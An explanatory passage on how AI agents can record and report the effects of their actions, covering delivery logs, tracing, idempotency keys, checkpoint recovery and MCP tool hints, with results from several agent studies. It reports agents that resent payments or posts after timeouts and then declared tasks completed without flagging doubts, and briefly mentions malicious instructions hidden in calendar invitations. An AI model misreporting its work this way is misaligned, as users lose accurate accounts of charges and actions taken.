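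Delivery logs can also be missing entries. GitHub's *Incident with Webhooks* (2026) describes 20 minutes on 14 July in which some messages reached their destinations but never appeared in the delivery log. GitHub's *Incident With Webhooks* (2026), on a fault in June, reports that for almost eight hours about 11% of deliveries lacked a field that identifies the app installation involved. GitHub delivered these messages, but customers who relied on that field to check or route them couldn't process them.

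Occasionally the sender never creates the event that should have triggered the webhook. Stripe's *Manage webhook endpoints* warns that such an event is permanently lost and won't appear in any list. Stripe sends a separate alert that identifies the affected payment, and advises the developer to look up the payment directly. Likewise, an agent that can read the invoice should check the date there instead of inferring it from a delivery log.

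The order in which webhooks arrive is poor evidence of what happened first. When a customer starts a subscription, Stripe may send separate events for the subscription, the invoice, its payment and the charge, in any order. Many Stripe events have timestamps in whole seconds, so two events can have the same timestamp. An agent that built a timeline from arrival order might report that the user paid an invoice before the seller created it.

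In the workshop case, an administrator might show the agent a log of three successful deliveries at 10:02. The agent could then add to line (b): "The database sent the new date to three programs, and all three received it. I can't see what they did with it."

### Following a request with a trace

A delivery log records one step between two systems. A trace uses a shared identifier to link the steps of one request across several systems, so it can also show what the second system did and which system it called next.

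Most modern tracing tools can use the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard Trace Context. The first service creates a random trace identifier of 32 characters. When it calls another service, it attaches a header containing this identifier, a second identifier for the step that made the call, and a flag showing whether the caller is recording the trace. The next service records its own step, then passes on the same trace identifier with its own step identifier. Each service sends its records to a collector, which uses the step identifiers to work out which step called which.

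Suppose the user's company runs the agent, the customer database and the courier program, and has set up tracing in all three. The agent's change to the workshop date could then pass through five services:

| Service | Who runs it | Trace identifier | What the user's company can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent's software | User's company | 4bf9... | The call to change the date |
| 2. Customer database | User's company | 4bf9... | The edit and the webhook |
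| 3. Courier program | User's company | 4bf9... | The request to the courier company, and the answer "accepted" |
| 4. Courier's booking service | Courier company | a81c... | Nothing |
| 5. Courier's van schedule | Courier company | a81c... | Nothing |

The trail ends at the courier company because its booking service starts a new trace. The W3C standard allows this at the entrance to a secure network, partly to stop outsiders from using the trace header in an attack. Even if the courier company kept the original identifier, its records would go to its own collector, which the user's company can't search. The response "accepted" could mean only that the courier company had queued the request.

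The user's company can still use the trace to find out whom to ask. If the courier's reply included a booking number, the agent should put it in the manifest, because the courier's staff can search for it even if they don't recognize the trace identifier.

### Why a missing step proves little

Recording every request can take a lot of computing resources, so many companies keep only a sample. Google's 2010 paper on Dapper, its tracing system, which strongly influenced later tools, reports that tracing every web search in a test made the average response take about 16% longer. Dapper's first production version recorded about one request in 1,024. The flag in the header lets later services follow the first one's decision, so they can keep or drop the whole trace.

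That worked well for services with huge numbers of requests, because any common problem would soon appear in the sample, but it would work badly for an errand that happens once. If each of the workshop agent's six calls started its own trace, the chance of keeping any of them at that rate would be about 0.6%. The Dapper team also found that quieter services needed higher sampling rates. A company that wants to use traces as evidence of what its agents did should record every agent request. This is probably practical, since agents usually make far fewer requests than a search engine receives.

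Some systems instead wait until a request ends to decide whether to keep its trace, and keep those with errors or unusual delays. This helps engineers find faults, but it discards traces that a manifest needs. An automation that sent the client an incorrect invoice without any error or delay would look like a healthy request.

Even a fully recorded trace might lack the courier program's step. The program's developer may never have set up tracing, or the program may have lost the identifier when it put the work in a queue. It may have moved the delivery and then crashed before sending its record to the collector, or it may not have run. The agent can't tell these apart from the gap alone, so it shouldn't write "the courier program did not run" without other evidence.

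OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises traces, has written conventions for agents and for MCP. They define separate steps for running an agent and for calling a tool. The MCP conventions put the trace identifier in the message to the server so that the server's steps can join the trace. In early 2026, the project still marked both sets of conventions as in development, so names may change and products may record steps differently.

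Because a tool call's arguments and result may contain private data, these conventions also leave them out by default. A trace that follows the default would show that the agent called an email tool at 10:00, but not whom it wrote to. The agent's own call log is a better source for the recipient, while the trace is more useful for what happened after the call.

### The cost to the people being watched

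Much of the missing evidence is about people who never agreed to provide it. To find out when the caterer or any guest opened the email, the agent has to monitor that person. Hansen and Melnikov warn that someone could use requests for read receipts to monitor a person's reading habits, and that receipts from members of a mailing list could reveal who is on it. They recommend asking for the recipient's consent partly for this reason.

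Email tracking is a bigger privacy problem when agents do it, because of their scale. A person who tracks one email learns when one recipient opened it, but a company whose agents send mail for millions of users could record when a large part of the population reads those messages. EU privacy regulators have said that the consent rules for cookies also cover tracking images in emails.

Webhooks raise a similar problem. An agent could watch for a refund by subscribing to a company's Stripe events. But Stripe warns that the key the agent would need to create that subscription would also let it read any event on the account, including events about customers whose records it couldn't otherwise access with that key.

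Better evidence can protect third parties as well as users. For example, a user who knew that a caterer had seen an event's new date might phone before changing it again. Businesses also willingly share a good deal of evidence, such as order confirmations and parcel tracking.

But secret tracking is a poor way to get this benefit. A tracking image can at best show that someone opened the email, while the user needs to know whether the caterer has acted on it. If the agent asks for a confirmation instead, the caterer decides what to reveal, and the answer is more useful than the time an image loaded. If the message is urgent, such as a warning about a guest's allergy, the user should phone.

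The same reasoning doesn't justify asking for confirmation from strangers who never wanted the email, so the agent should accept that it won't find out. If the caterer hasn't answered by 13:00, line (c) can include "no reply by 13:00, so I don't know whether anyone has read the email", and the user can decide whether to call.

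## When the agent cannot tell whether its own action took effect

So far, the workshop agent has at least known that its own calls succeeded. Suppose instead that it sends a request to pay the $400 deposit, and its software reports a timeout because no answer came. The request may never have reached the payment service. The service may have charged the card, but its answer was lost on the way back. Or the request may still be in a queue, and the charge will come later. If the agent pays again, the user might pay $800. If it doesn't, the caterer might never get a deposit. The agent is now uncertain about line (d) itself, as well as about what the payment caused.

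### Two generals and a printed cheque

Computer scientists often introduce this difficulty with the Two Generals problem. Two armies will win only if they attack at the same time, and their generals can communicate only by messengers whom the enemy may capture. One general proposes attacking at dawn but can't know whether the message arrived, so the other sends a confirmation. The second general can't know whether the confirmation arrived, and if the first general sends another confirmation in reply, he can't know whether that one arrived either.

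No number of messages can guarantee a joint attack. If any plan could, one would need the fewest messages. The enemy might capture that plan's last messenger, so the plan would have to work without the last message. But then a plan with one fewer message would also work, which is a contradiction.

The agent has an easier task than the generals, because it needs the payment to happen exactly once but doesn't need both sides to be certain at the same moment. Repeating the request until it gets an answer guarantees at least one payment, and never repeating it guarantees at most one, but neither policy guarantees exactly one.

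A related problem arises when programs recover from crashes. A program can periodically save a copy of its state, called a checkpoint, and restart from the latest one after a crash. This restores the program's own state but not the "outside world", which *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* defines as the input and output devices that cannot roll back. If a program prints a cheque, crashes and restarts from a checkpoint made before the printing, it will print a second cheque. Before sending any output, the program must therefore ensure that no later crash will return it to a state from before that output. This is called the output commit problem, and solving it usually means saving more state first, which delays the output.

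### Why checking is not enough

Before paying the $400 again, a careful agent would check the payment service's list of recent charges, if it has one. But a missing charge doesn't always mean that the first request failed, as Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*

The proof uses a concept called observation equivalence. After sending a request, the agent can't directly see whether the service did nothing, carried the request out, will carry it out later, carried out part of it, or carried it out twice. Two of these outcomes are observation-equivalent for a given response if the response is equally likely under both and every check made before the effect becomes visible gives the same result under both. For example, a timeout looks the same whether the service did nothing, finished the job or hasn't started yet.

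Consider a request that has no idempotency key and that the service would carry out again if it arrived again. Three quantities matter:

- *T* is the time within which the agent always gets the task done if its original request was lost.
- *λ* is the read delay, the time before a finished change shows up when the agent checks.
- *δ* is the time after the timeout at which the original request lands, if it was only late.

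Li's proposition is that the agent is certain to cause a duplicate whenever

$$\delta > T + \lambda$$

Suppose the agent always finishes within 10 minutes, the list of charges runs 2 minutes behind, and the late request lands after 15 minutes. Since 15 is more than 12, the user pays twice. The table, which puts the timeout at 10:00, shows why.

| Time | If the request was lost | If the request is still on its way |
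|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Timeout | Timeout |
| 10:09 | The list shows no charge | The list shows no charge |
| 10:10 | The agent pays again | The agent pays again |
| 10:15 | Nothing happens | The original payment goes through |
| 10:17 | The list shows one charge | The list shows two charges |

An agent that has promised to finish a payment by 10:10 can keep that promise only by resending the request if the first one was lost. If the first request is still on its way, the agent sees exactly the same things up to 10:10, so it pays again in that case too. A more intelligent agent would have the same evidence. Choosing at random wouldn't help either, because the agent would be equally likely to resend in both cases.

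The proof covers more cases than the inequality suggests. If the original payment went through at 10:09, the list wouldn't show it until 10:11, and an agent that paid again at 10:10 would still duplicate it.

The agent can avoid this problem by not promising to finish the task. It can stop and ask the user, or report the payment as uncertain. If the service guarantees that no request takes effect more than, say, 5 minutes after a timeout, the agent can also check 7 minutes after the timeout and trust the result. Li notes that few services document such a limit.

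### How a key makes repetition harmless

An idempotency key lets an agent retry a request without repeating the action, even if the agent cannot tell whether the first attempt took effect. The agent's software creates an identifier, such as "workshop-deposit-1", and sends it with the payment request. The service stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the service does not charge again and returns the original result.

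Li's second proposition is that if an agent keeps resending a request with the same key until it gets an answer, the request will be executed exactly once in all five hidden outcomes. The key prevents a second execution because every copy of the request carries it, including the one still on its way, and the answer confirms that the request was executed at least once. The agent may never learn which copy was executed, but a manifest can correctly list a single $400 payment.

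The service must also be able to resume a half-finished batch of changes where it stopped, and the key must stay the same on every attempt, which is harder for agents to ensure than for ordinary programs. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a language model writes each request afresh, so a retry may differ from the original and no longer match its key. It is safer for ordinary software to create one key for each intended action and attach it to every attempt, whatever the model writes.

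Deriving the key from the contents of the request has the opposite risk. If the user wanted two identical $400 payments in one task, the service would treat the second as a repeat and ignore it.

### 25,930 simulated errands

Li also measured how agents cope, using a simulation called LIMBO. Its six services handle social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software releases. An agent might have to announce a product on two platforms, open a ticket and email a summary, doing each exactly once. The simulation makes one chosen request go wrong and keeps a hidden ledger of everything the services actually did. The experiments covered 25,930 episodes with nine models from five companies.

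The table gives the share of episodes with a duplicate when each fault occurred. The last two columns cover the same four models with and without keys on every request that could cause a duplicate. One of the four models is weaker than the rest.

| What went wrong | Six frontier models, ordinary tools | Four models, ordinary tools | Four models, keys available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service did the work but its answer was lost | 0.5% | 9% | 4% |
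| The service did the work but reported an error | 8% | 21% | 6% |
| The request was still in flight | 56% | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 74% | 7% |

When only the response is lost, an agent can check whether its action took effect, and the frontier models nearly always did. Checking failed when the request was still being processed. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a LinkedIn post and got a timeout. It looked at the list of posts, didn't find the post and published it again. The original appeared 90 seconds after the agent first sent it, and the agent reported the task as completed. GPT-6 Astra, facing the same fault on the same task, asked a human operator, and only one post went out. The simulated operator could look up what the service had done, which a user at home usually can't.

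Waiting was not a reliable fix. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a late request caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them had waited out the documented read delay, counting from the error, but that delay starts only when the request lands. A longer wait works if the service has a short, known limit on how late a request can land. When Li let requests land anywhere between 40 seconds and two hours later, waiting up to an hour before checking led to exactly one execution in 84% of episodes, and the average episode took about 50 simulated minutes. With keys that software attached automatically, the rate was 94% and the time was a minute and a half.

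Agents also duplicated more of the changes they could look up in a list (about 30%) than of those they couldn't (13%). The frontier models usually asked the operator when they had no list, but trusted a list when they had one, even though it couldn't show a request that hadn't taken effect yet. An empty list of charges is therefore weak evidence that a payment failed, especially soon after the timeout.

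Making keys available on every such request cut the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. Models attached a key in 98% of episodes without extra help. When a request was late and the agent reused its original key, none of the 432 attempts produced a duplicate. Most of the remaining duplicates with late requests came from agents that had sent the original request without a key, and two came from agents that changed the key on the retry.

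Some software automatically resends failed requests without notifying the model. In LIMBO, everything happened exactly once in 72% of faulty episodes without this resending, but in only 50% with it. Resending can also make a manifest incomplete. If the agent's software logs requests before they reach the layer that resends them, the log will show one payment request even if three were sent.

### What the agents reported

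Each agent had to finish with a short report that included a list of operations whose outcome it was unsure of. In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes contained a duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them, and in 80% it also listed no uncertain operations.

These figures don't show that the agents were hiding anything. When the network delivered a request twice, the agent received an ordinary success message and had no reason to suspect a duplicate. A timeout, however, was a warning that a retry might create one. An agent that resends a payment after a timeout should mention both attempts, even if the retry succeeds and a check shows one charge, so that the user can look for a second charge a day later.

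When Li removed the instruction to do everything exactly once, duplicates rose from 58% to 71% for late requests and from 12% to 22% for faults that a check could resolve. Few people who ask an agent to pay a caterer would think to add "exactly once", so the main results may understate how often agents duplicate actions in ordinary use.

Because Li caused every fault deliberately, the results don't show how often such faults happen. In episodes without a fault, the agents caused no duplicates. If one request in 10,000 were still in flight at its timeout, a 56% duplicate rate would produce about one duplicate in 18,000 requests. Real services may also not match the delays Li chose, which were a fixed 90 seconds and a range up to two hours. The simulation is better for comparing models, because every model faces the same fault. Its ledger also shows duplicates that nobody could count reliably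 in real companies' systems. The impossibility proof doesn't depend on the simulation.

### Changing the tool and keeping the model

Two other studies support the conclusion that the tool matters as much as the model. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran each task twice, once normally and once with a fault. In their main experiment, the service made the change but its response was lost. Software around the model then resent any failed call up to three times. With two small open-weight models, this caused duplicates in 512 of 960 trials (53%). The rate was 66% with the more capable Gemini 3.8 Flash and 51% with GLM-5.2.

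Gemini 3.8 Flash did much better in LIMBO, where it duplicated its action in 14% of episodes with faults that a check could resolve. The tasks differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the gap is probably because the model in LIMBO could check before resending, while the software in UndoBench resent the call regardless.

Attaching keys reduced the small models' duplicates only to 45%, because just three of the 12 test tasks used services that recognised the keys. Those three tasks had no duplicates. When Sah and colleagues added key support to all 12 services and tested the two commercial models, duplicates fell to zero. An agent's log might therefore show a key on every request even though most services ignored it, so the log alone isn't evidence that a payment happened only once.

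Keys also failed when a fault interrupted an operation with several parts. On four such tasks, neither blind retries nor a key on each call recovered any of the runs that the agent could have completed without the fault. Checking before retrying recovered 26% of those runs, all on one task. On another task, an interrupted operation left behind a lock file that made every later attempt fail. The service has to be able to resume a half-finished job, which is why Li made that a condition. For a manifest, this means that an action may have only partly taken effect, in which case the author should list its parts separately.

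In *Callability Is Not Operability*, Wang (2026) changed only what the tool offered, keeping the task, model and fault the same. A tool can help an agent in doubt either by revealing the hidden state, for example with a reliable status check, or by making the same next step safe in every possible state, as an idempotency key does. Across three models, tools designed to make repetition safe reduced duplicates by 57 percentage points. Tools that let the agent verify the result reduced false final claims by 28 points.

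The benefit of verification depended heavily on the model. False claims fell by 48 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 35 for Qwen 3.7 Plus, but GPT-5.6 Sol was already cautious enough to avoid them and gained nothing. As in LIMBO, the faults were introduced deliberately, so the results show how the tools affect outcomes when a fault occurs, but not how often faults occur. Wang also repeated the duplicate test on a real database, where the weaker tools caused nine duplicates and the better ones none.

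### When restoring an agent erases the record

If an agent crashes partway through an errand and restarts from a checkpoint, the output commit problem can leave its manifest incomplete. Suppose the agent saves its state at 10:00, pays the deposit at 10:01 and crashes at 10:02. After its software restores the 10:00 checkpoint, the card is still charged, but the agent has no record of the payment. It may pay again. If the user changes the plan instead, the agent will write a manifest that omits the deposit.

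Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, call this an unrecorded external effect. In one of their examples, an agent asks a cloud service for a new access credential and crashes before recording the credential's identifier. After restarting, it asks for another and manages that one correctly. The original credential still works, but the agent has no record of it, so nobody knows to cancel it.

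Such effects appeared in 40 of 1,735 test runs (2.3%), across five systems that save and restore agents. The figure is low largely because most tasks involved local files or simulated worlds. An agent that mostly sends email and makes payments would have many more chances to lose a record.

Saving before acting, instead of after, doesn't solve the problem. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows with payments, messages and changes to online resources, and forced a failure between the action and the save. Recovery repeated or skipped an action in 90 cases when the agent acted first and in 93 when it saved first. Such high rates are unsurprising, since the experiment always interrupted the agent at the worst moment. But the order does affect which error a manifest can contain. It can omit a payment the agent made if the agent acts first, or list one it never made if the agent saves first.

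A better log would have two entries for each action and be kept somewhere that the restore doesn't affect. The software writes "about to pay $400, key workshop-deposit-1" before the call and adds the result afterwards. If the log has the first entry but no result after a crash, the outcome is unknown, and the software can safely resend the request with the same key.

Agent software often lacks this protection. *ACRFence* (2026) surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found that none ensured that a tool call ran exactly once. It warns that a restored agent may write a new identifier, which would make a bank treat the repeat as a new payment. Wang and colleagues add that frameworks often don't record which effects have already gone out. They used an AI model to classify 95 failed agent runs. By its classification, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35, and in most of the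 others the mistake was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Because an AI model made these judgements, the exact count is less reliable than the general pattern.

### Holding effects back

Some problems disappear if the agent's actions take effect only at the end. A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them happen or none do. *Cordon* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents. The software makes local changes in a private copy of the files and holds emails, payments and other outside actions in an outbox. When the agent has finished, Cordon checks the whole plan. If the plan passes, Cordon makes the local changes permanent and releases the outbox. Otherwise, it discards everything.

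In the workshop case, Cordon could hold the email to the caterer while the agent finds out whether the Friday booking goes through. If the room is taken, the agent can delete the email before anyone reads it. The user could also review the pending actions in the outbox, which is more useful for preventing mistakes than reviewing a manifest of completed ones.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows designed to break a rule, for example by putting a secret into an outgoing message. Cordon stopped all 45 before the harm occurred, while methods based on existing defences stopped 14. When a person had to approve the risky actions, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26. None of these tests measured duplicate payments.

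The protection ends when an action leaves the outbox. Cordon can't recall a released email, and a released payment can time out like any other. After a crash, Cordon resends a released action only if it has evidence that the earlier attempt failed. Otherwise, it marks the action for review. This avoids charging the user twice, but the caterer may not have been paid at all. Cordon also covers only actions that pass through it and whose effects it can observe, so an unsupported plugin could send an email that never appears in the outbox.

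Some actions can't wait until the end. If the agent needs the caterer's answer before it changes the date everywhere else, it has to send that email early. A sensible compromise would be to hold back every action that the agent doesn't need an answer to, and to release the hardest-to-undo actions last.

### Line (d) after a timeout

If the deposit times out at 10:05 and the caterer's website doesn't accept a key, the agent should not pay again just because one list is empty. It can check the user's card account and ask the caterer whether an order arrived. If neither settles the question, line (d) could read: "At 10:05 I asked the caterer's website to charge $400 and got no answer. At 10:20 your card account showed no charge, but one may still appear. I haven't tried again, because that could charge you twice. The caterer can tell you whether it has your order."

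If the agent tried again, the manifest should list both attempts: "I sent the $400 payment at 10:05 and got no answer, then sent it again at 10:12 and got an approval. If you see two charges, you can ask the caterer to refund one." A later version should keep both charges and add the refund.

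## What a change record can mean by "complete"

A user who has read all six lines of the workshop's manifest, including the doubts about the deposit, may still want to know whether anything is missing. The answer depends on the reporting boundary, which is the set of systems and the period that the manifest claims to cover. A manifest is complete for a boundary if it lists every effect that occurred inside it. It is accurate if everything it lists happened. If *E* is the set of effects that occurred, *B* the set of possible effects inside the boundary and *M* the set the manifest lists, then

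$$\text{complete for } B:\ \ E \cap B \subseteq M \qquad\qquad \text{accurate}:\ \ M \subseteq E$$

This adapts a definition from *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023). The paper studies large collections of facts such as Wikidata, which may be complete for one question (who has won the Nobel Prize in Physics?) and have gaps everywhere else. It defines a collection's recall as the share of all true statements that appear in it. Suppose ten changes occurred inside a manifest's boundary, and the manifest lists nine, eight of which happened. Its recall is 80% (eight of ten), and 89% of its lines are accurate (eight of nine).

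The user could check accuracy by going through the nine lines, but measuring recall requires knowing about all ten changes. Financial auditors test the two properties separately for this reason. They check whether recorded sales happened by picking entries in the accounts and looking for the matching delivery notes. They check whether any sales are missing by starting from the delivery notes and looking for each one in the accounts. An agent can't do the second check for changes inside the catering firm because it has no equivalent records of what happened there.

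An author could also make a manifest complete by narrowing its boundary. Almost any manifest is complete if its boundary is "the calendar, between 10:00 and 10:01". The boundary should therefore include at least every system the agent called and extend to the agent's last check.

The effects also need a clear definition. Razniewski and colleagues point out that nobody could list all of Albert Einstein's hobbies, because it's unclear whether going for a walk counts as one. "Everyone the new date inconvenienced" is unclear in the same way, but "every email the calendar service sent about the new date" is clearly defined.

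### Four grades

| Grade | Evidence the author needs | What it adds in the workshop case |
|---|---|---|
| All calls made | A log that also captures browser clicks and automatic resends | The six lines of the log |
| All changed state in systems the agent's side can read | Readings before and after, plus edit histories | A booking number that the courier program wrote into the customer database |
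| All automatic effects that connected services disclose | Receipts and delivery logs | The three programs that received the new date |
| All effects whatever | A view of every system and person involved | The client the caterer turned away |

Each grade includes the ones above it in the table. A careful developer can record all calls, because this depends mostly on the agent's own software. Recording all readable changes is harder, because comparing states misses anything that changed and changed back, but it is realistic for a few systems that keep edit histories.

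A manifest can meet the grade for disclosed effects without listing any such effects. If the connected services disclose nothing, listing every readable change is enough. An author who claims this grade should therefore name the services that disclosed something.

### What readers assume about a missing line

A reader who makes the closed-world assumption takes anything a list omits to be false, while one who makes the open-world assumption takes it to be unknown. In an example from Razniewski and colleagues, a knowledge base gives Marie Curie's citizenship only as Polish. Asked whether she was Australian, the first reader answers "no" and the second answers "unknown". "No" happens to be right, but the same reasoning would wrongly deny that she was French.

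Users will probably read a manifest as closed, because most similar lists are closed. A shop receipt lists everything the shop charged for, and a bank statement lists every transaction that posted in the period. People also expect someone who has run an errand for them to mention anything important, so if they hear nothing, they assume nothing important happened. They would be right about the agent's own calls. If the log captured every call and contains no second deletion, the agent didn't delete a second page. But a user who reasoned the same way about the courier would conclude that nobody had moved the delivery.

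Treating the whole manifest as open would be too cautious. Razniewski and colleagues note that the open-world assumption never allows the answer "no", and a user who asks whether the agent deleted anything else should be able to get that answer. Database researchers compromise by having the author state which parts of a collection are complete, and readers treat the rest as open. The workshop's manifest could be closed for the agent's calls and open for whatever happened at the catering firm.

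### Why nobody can guarantee a list of all effects

Suppose the caterer has committed to Friday, and another client may or may not phone to ask for the same day. The argument against promising the highest grade has four premises:

1. An author writes a manifest from what the agent's side has observed, plus general knowledge.
2. Some states of third parties send no observation back. If the caterer refuses a client by phone, no message to the agent mentions it.
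3. Two worlds are therefore possible that differ only in such a state. In one, a client phoned at 10:30 and the caterer refused. In the other, nobody phoned. The agent receives exactly the same messages in both.
4. Given the same evidence, the same method produces the same manifest.

Listing the refusal makes that manifest inaccurate if nobody phoned, and omitting it makes the manifest incomplete if somebody did. No method can therefore guarantee a manifest that is both accurate and complete for all effects. Choosing at random doesn't provide that guarantee either. A method that lists the refusal with probability *p* is right with probability *p* if somebody phoned and 1 − *p* if nobody did, so it fails at least half the time in at least one of the two cases.

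Li's proof about late payments also relies on two worlds that look the same to the agent. But a late payment eventually shows up on a statement, while the refused client may never appear in anything the agent can read.

The argument rules out a guarantee that a manifest is complete, but a manifest could still be complete. If the new date had no further effects, the six lines would be complete, though their author couldn't know it. The argument also doesn't apply where the second premise is false. Li's simulated services keep a ledger of every effect and involve no real people, so a manifest copied from the ledger could list everything.

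### Three objections

**One provider may run every system involved.** Google, for example, could run the agent, the user's calendar, and the guests' calendars and mailboxes. Its internal records could then show which emails went out and which calendar entries moved. This objection is right about most of the automatic effects in line (a), and many companies do buy all these services from one provider. But the provider couldn't show the user what is in the guests' mailboxes without violating the guests' privacy, and it has no record of a guest telling her assistant in a corridor about Friday.

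**Services could publish their subscribers.** If the customer database returned a list of the programs it notified, line (b) could name the invoice and courier programs. Even from a bare count, such as "3 programs notified", the user would know there was something to check, and the count would reveal little about the company's systems. Publishing subscribers would significantly improve the grade for disclosed effects, but the list would have the same gaps as any subscription list. Following the effects further would require every company along the chain to publish its subscribers too, and some chains end with a person, who has no such list.

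**A model can predict hidden effects but can't confirm that they happened.** A good model might well guess that a caterer who commits to Friday will turn other clients away, and such guesses can improve the list of possible effects. But the model has the same evidence whether or not the caterer refused anyone, so it makes the same prediction in either case. If caterers in this position refuse someone 30% of the time, the best forecast is 30%, which helps the user but doesn't settle whether this caterer did. Small errors also add up over a long list. A model that is right about each of 20 independent hidden effects 95% of the time gets the whole list right only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

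### The four hints in MCP

Services can already disclose a little about a tool's effects in advance. MCP lets a server attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool.

| Hint | What "yes" means | If the server omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool doesn't modify its environment | No |
| Destructive | The tool may delete or overwrite things, as well as add them | Yes |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no additional effect | No |
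| Open world | The tool may interact with an "open world" of external entities | Yes |

The defaults are worst-case values, so a client should treat a tool without hints as one that may destroy data and interact with external entities. In the Model Context Protocol schema's examples for the open-world hint, a web search tool is open, while a memory tool's "domain of interaction is closed".

The open-world hint is the closest of the four to a warning about third parties. Google sets it to "no" for its tools that create and update calendar events, although both tools email every guest by default. Google does mark its tool for sending chat messages as open-world, even though everyone in a chat may be a colleague.

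Google's reference explains that a tool without the open-world label interacts only with "internal entities". Whether the calendar label is right depends on what counts as external, and developers disagree:

- **Anything outside a bounded account.** OpenAI's *Build an MCP server* allows "no" for a tool limited to a private account or workspace, even if another company hosts it. The label is right if the calendar is the account and the emails don't count.
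- **Anyone other than the user.** OpenAI's *Reference* wants "yes" if a tool publishes content or reaches outside the user's account. The label is wrong, because the emails go to other people's inboxes.
- **Anything beyond the MCP server.** Outreach's *Tool Annotations*, from a company that sells sales software, marks all its tools "yes" because they contact the company's own backend. The label is wrong, and nearly every online tool would need a "yes".
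- **Text that other people wrote.** omgitsads (2025), in *Add open world hints for tools*, proposed "yes" for tools on GitHub's MCP server that return user-generated content, so that clients could warn users not to trust it. The label is wrong, because the event record can include a description and guests' comments.

One could also defend the label by counting only the direct effect, since the tool changes an entry in Google's calendar and the emails are a downstream effect. Or "internal" could mean inside the user's company. The label would then be right for a team meeting but wrong for the workshop, which has four outside guests, and because the label is attached to the tool, it can't change with the guest list.

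Google's label is therefore defensible as a description of where the tool writes, but misleading about who is notified. Google also marks the update tool as idempotent. If an identical second call emailed the guests again, that label would be correct only for the calendar entry.

### What the hints can't do

The project's maintainers explained the hints' limits in March 2026. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026), in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a post on Model Context Protocol's blog, list four things the hints can't do:

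- They can't make a model resist malicious instructions in what it reads, such as a calendar invitation.
- They can't stop a dishonest server from calling a tool read-only and then deleting files.
- They can't enforce anything. A company that needs a guarantee has to restrict the agent's network access or run it in an isolated environment.
- They can't describe risks that arise from a combination of tools. A tool that searches email becomes more dangerous when the agent also has a tool that can send what it finds to a stranger.

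Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created MCP, raised a more basic doubt when developers first proposed the hints. He thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered what a client could do with a flag it couldn't trust. The maintainers compromised by letting each client decide how much weight to give a hint. Descriptions can also be inaccurate through carelessness rather than dishonesty. *Don’t believe everything you read* (2026) analysed 10,240 MCP servers for mismatches between how their tools are described and what their code does.

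The main limitation of a manifest is that its hints describe the tool in general. An annotation on the tool's response could describe the particular call, for example "this change queued 12 emails, 4 of them to other companies". Hungerford and colleagues report that a new interest group would consider whether responses should carry such annotations. The group's charter, which Model Context Protocol dates to April, lists this as an open question, and the group can only make recommendations. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists the changes in the protocol's July revision, includes no annotations on responses.

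The July revision added a required field to every result, and its value for an ordinary result is "complete". This value means only that the server has finished answering and needs no more input. A developer who copied the field into a manifest would mislead users.

Response annotations would help with automatic effects, which are the ones a service can identify. Li's simulation suggests another useful addition. It gave the recovery software a longer description of each tool, including how to read a change back, how long the change takes to appear and which action would compensate for it. If a real service published these details, a record of all readable changes would be much easier to produce, but neither addition would reveal what the caterer did on the phone.

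### How other fields report what they leave out

A software bill of materials lists the components inside a program, so that a company can quickly find out whether it uses one with a newly discovered flaw. Components often contain other components, and suppliers may not know them all. US government guidance from 2021 tells suppliers to mark these gaps as "known unknowns", so that a component that contains nothing further is distinguished from one whose contents they don't know. Readers should assume that a list is incomplete unless its author states otherwise. A manifest could use the same distinction, because if it doesn't mention automations, a reader can't tell whether none ran or the author couldn't see whether any did. However, a customer can often scan software for components that the supplier missed, while nobody can scan the catering firm for effects that the manifest missed.

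In a financial audit, a scope limitation means the auditor couldn't get enough evidence about something, perhaps because they were appointed too late to watch the annual stock count. If the possible errors are material but confined to one part of the accounts, the auditor approves the accounts "except for" that part. If they could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor declines to give any opinion. A manifest's author could also grade gaps by how much they might matter, giving an uncertain $400 payment more prominence than an uncertain calendar alert. But a manifest is less reliable than an audit, because an auditor is independent and can demand documents, while an agent usually reports on its own work and has no right to see the caterer's books.

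Companies that report greenhouse gas emissions divide them into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, and Scope 2 covers those from producing the energy it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its value chain, from suppliers' factories to customers' use of its products. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's standard for Scope 3 requires companies to disclose and justify anything they exclude. If a supplier has no data, a company may use an industry average.

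Scope 3 is the closest of these precedents in subject, since it concerns effects in other organisations, but its main technique, estimating from averages, doesn't transfer. Averages work for emissions because tonnes of carbon dioxide add up and errors across thousands of purchases partly cancel out. The workshop has one courier, who either has the new date or doesn't, and the user can't learn which from an average. Emissions reports also count some emissions twice, because a supplier's Scope 1 is part of its customer's Scope 3. Similarly, if the caterer also uses an agent, both agents' manifests might list the refused client, and a company that added up the lost bookings would count that one twice.

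The "known unknowns" rule is the most useful of the three for a single errand, because the author can apply it line by line without estimating anything.

### Estimating what two logs both missed

A company that reviews thousands of agent actions may want to know how much its records leave out. Capture-recapture can sometimes provide an estimate. Biologists use it to estimate fish populations by marking the fish in one catch, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Razniewski and colleagues mention a similar approach for knowledge bases that uses the overlap between separate samples of Nobel Prize winners to estimate how many winners are missing.

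Suppose the agent's software logs 40 effects in a week. An administrator independently compiles a log of 30 from the services' own histories, and 24 effects appear in both. The administrator's log caught 24 of the 40 effects in the agent's log, or 60%. If it caught 60% of all effects, then its 30 entries are 60% of the total:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{40 \times 30}{24} = 50$$

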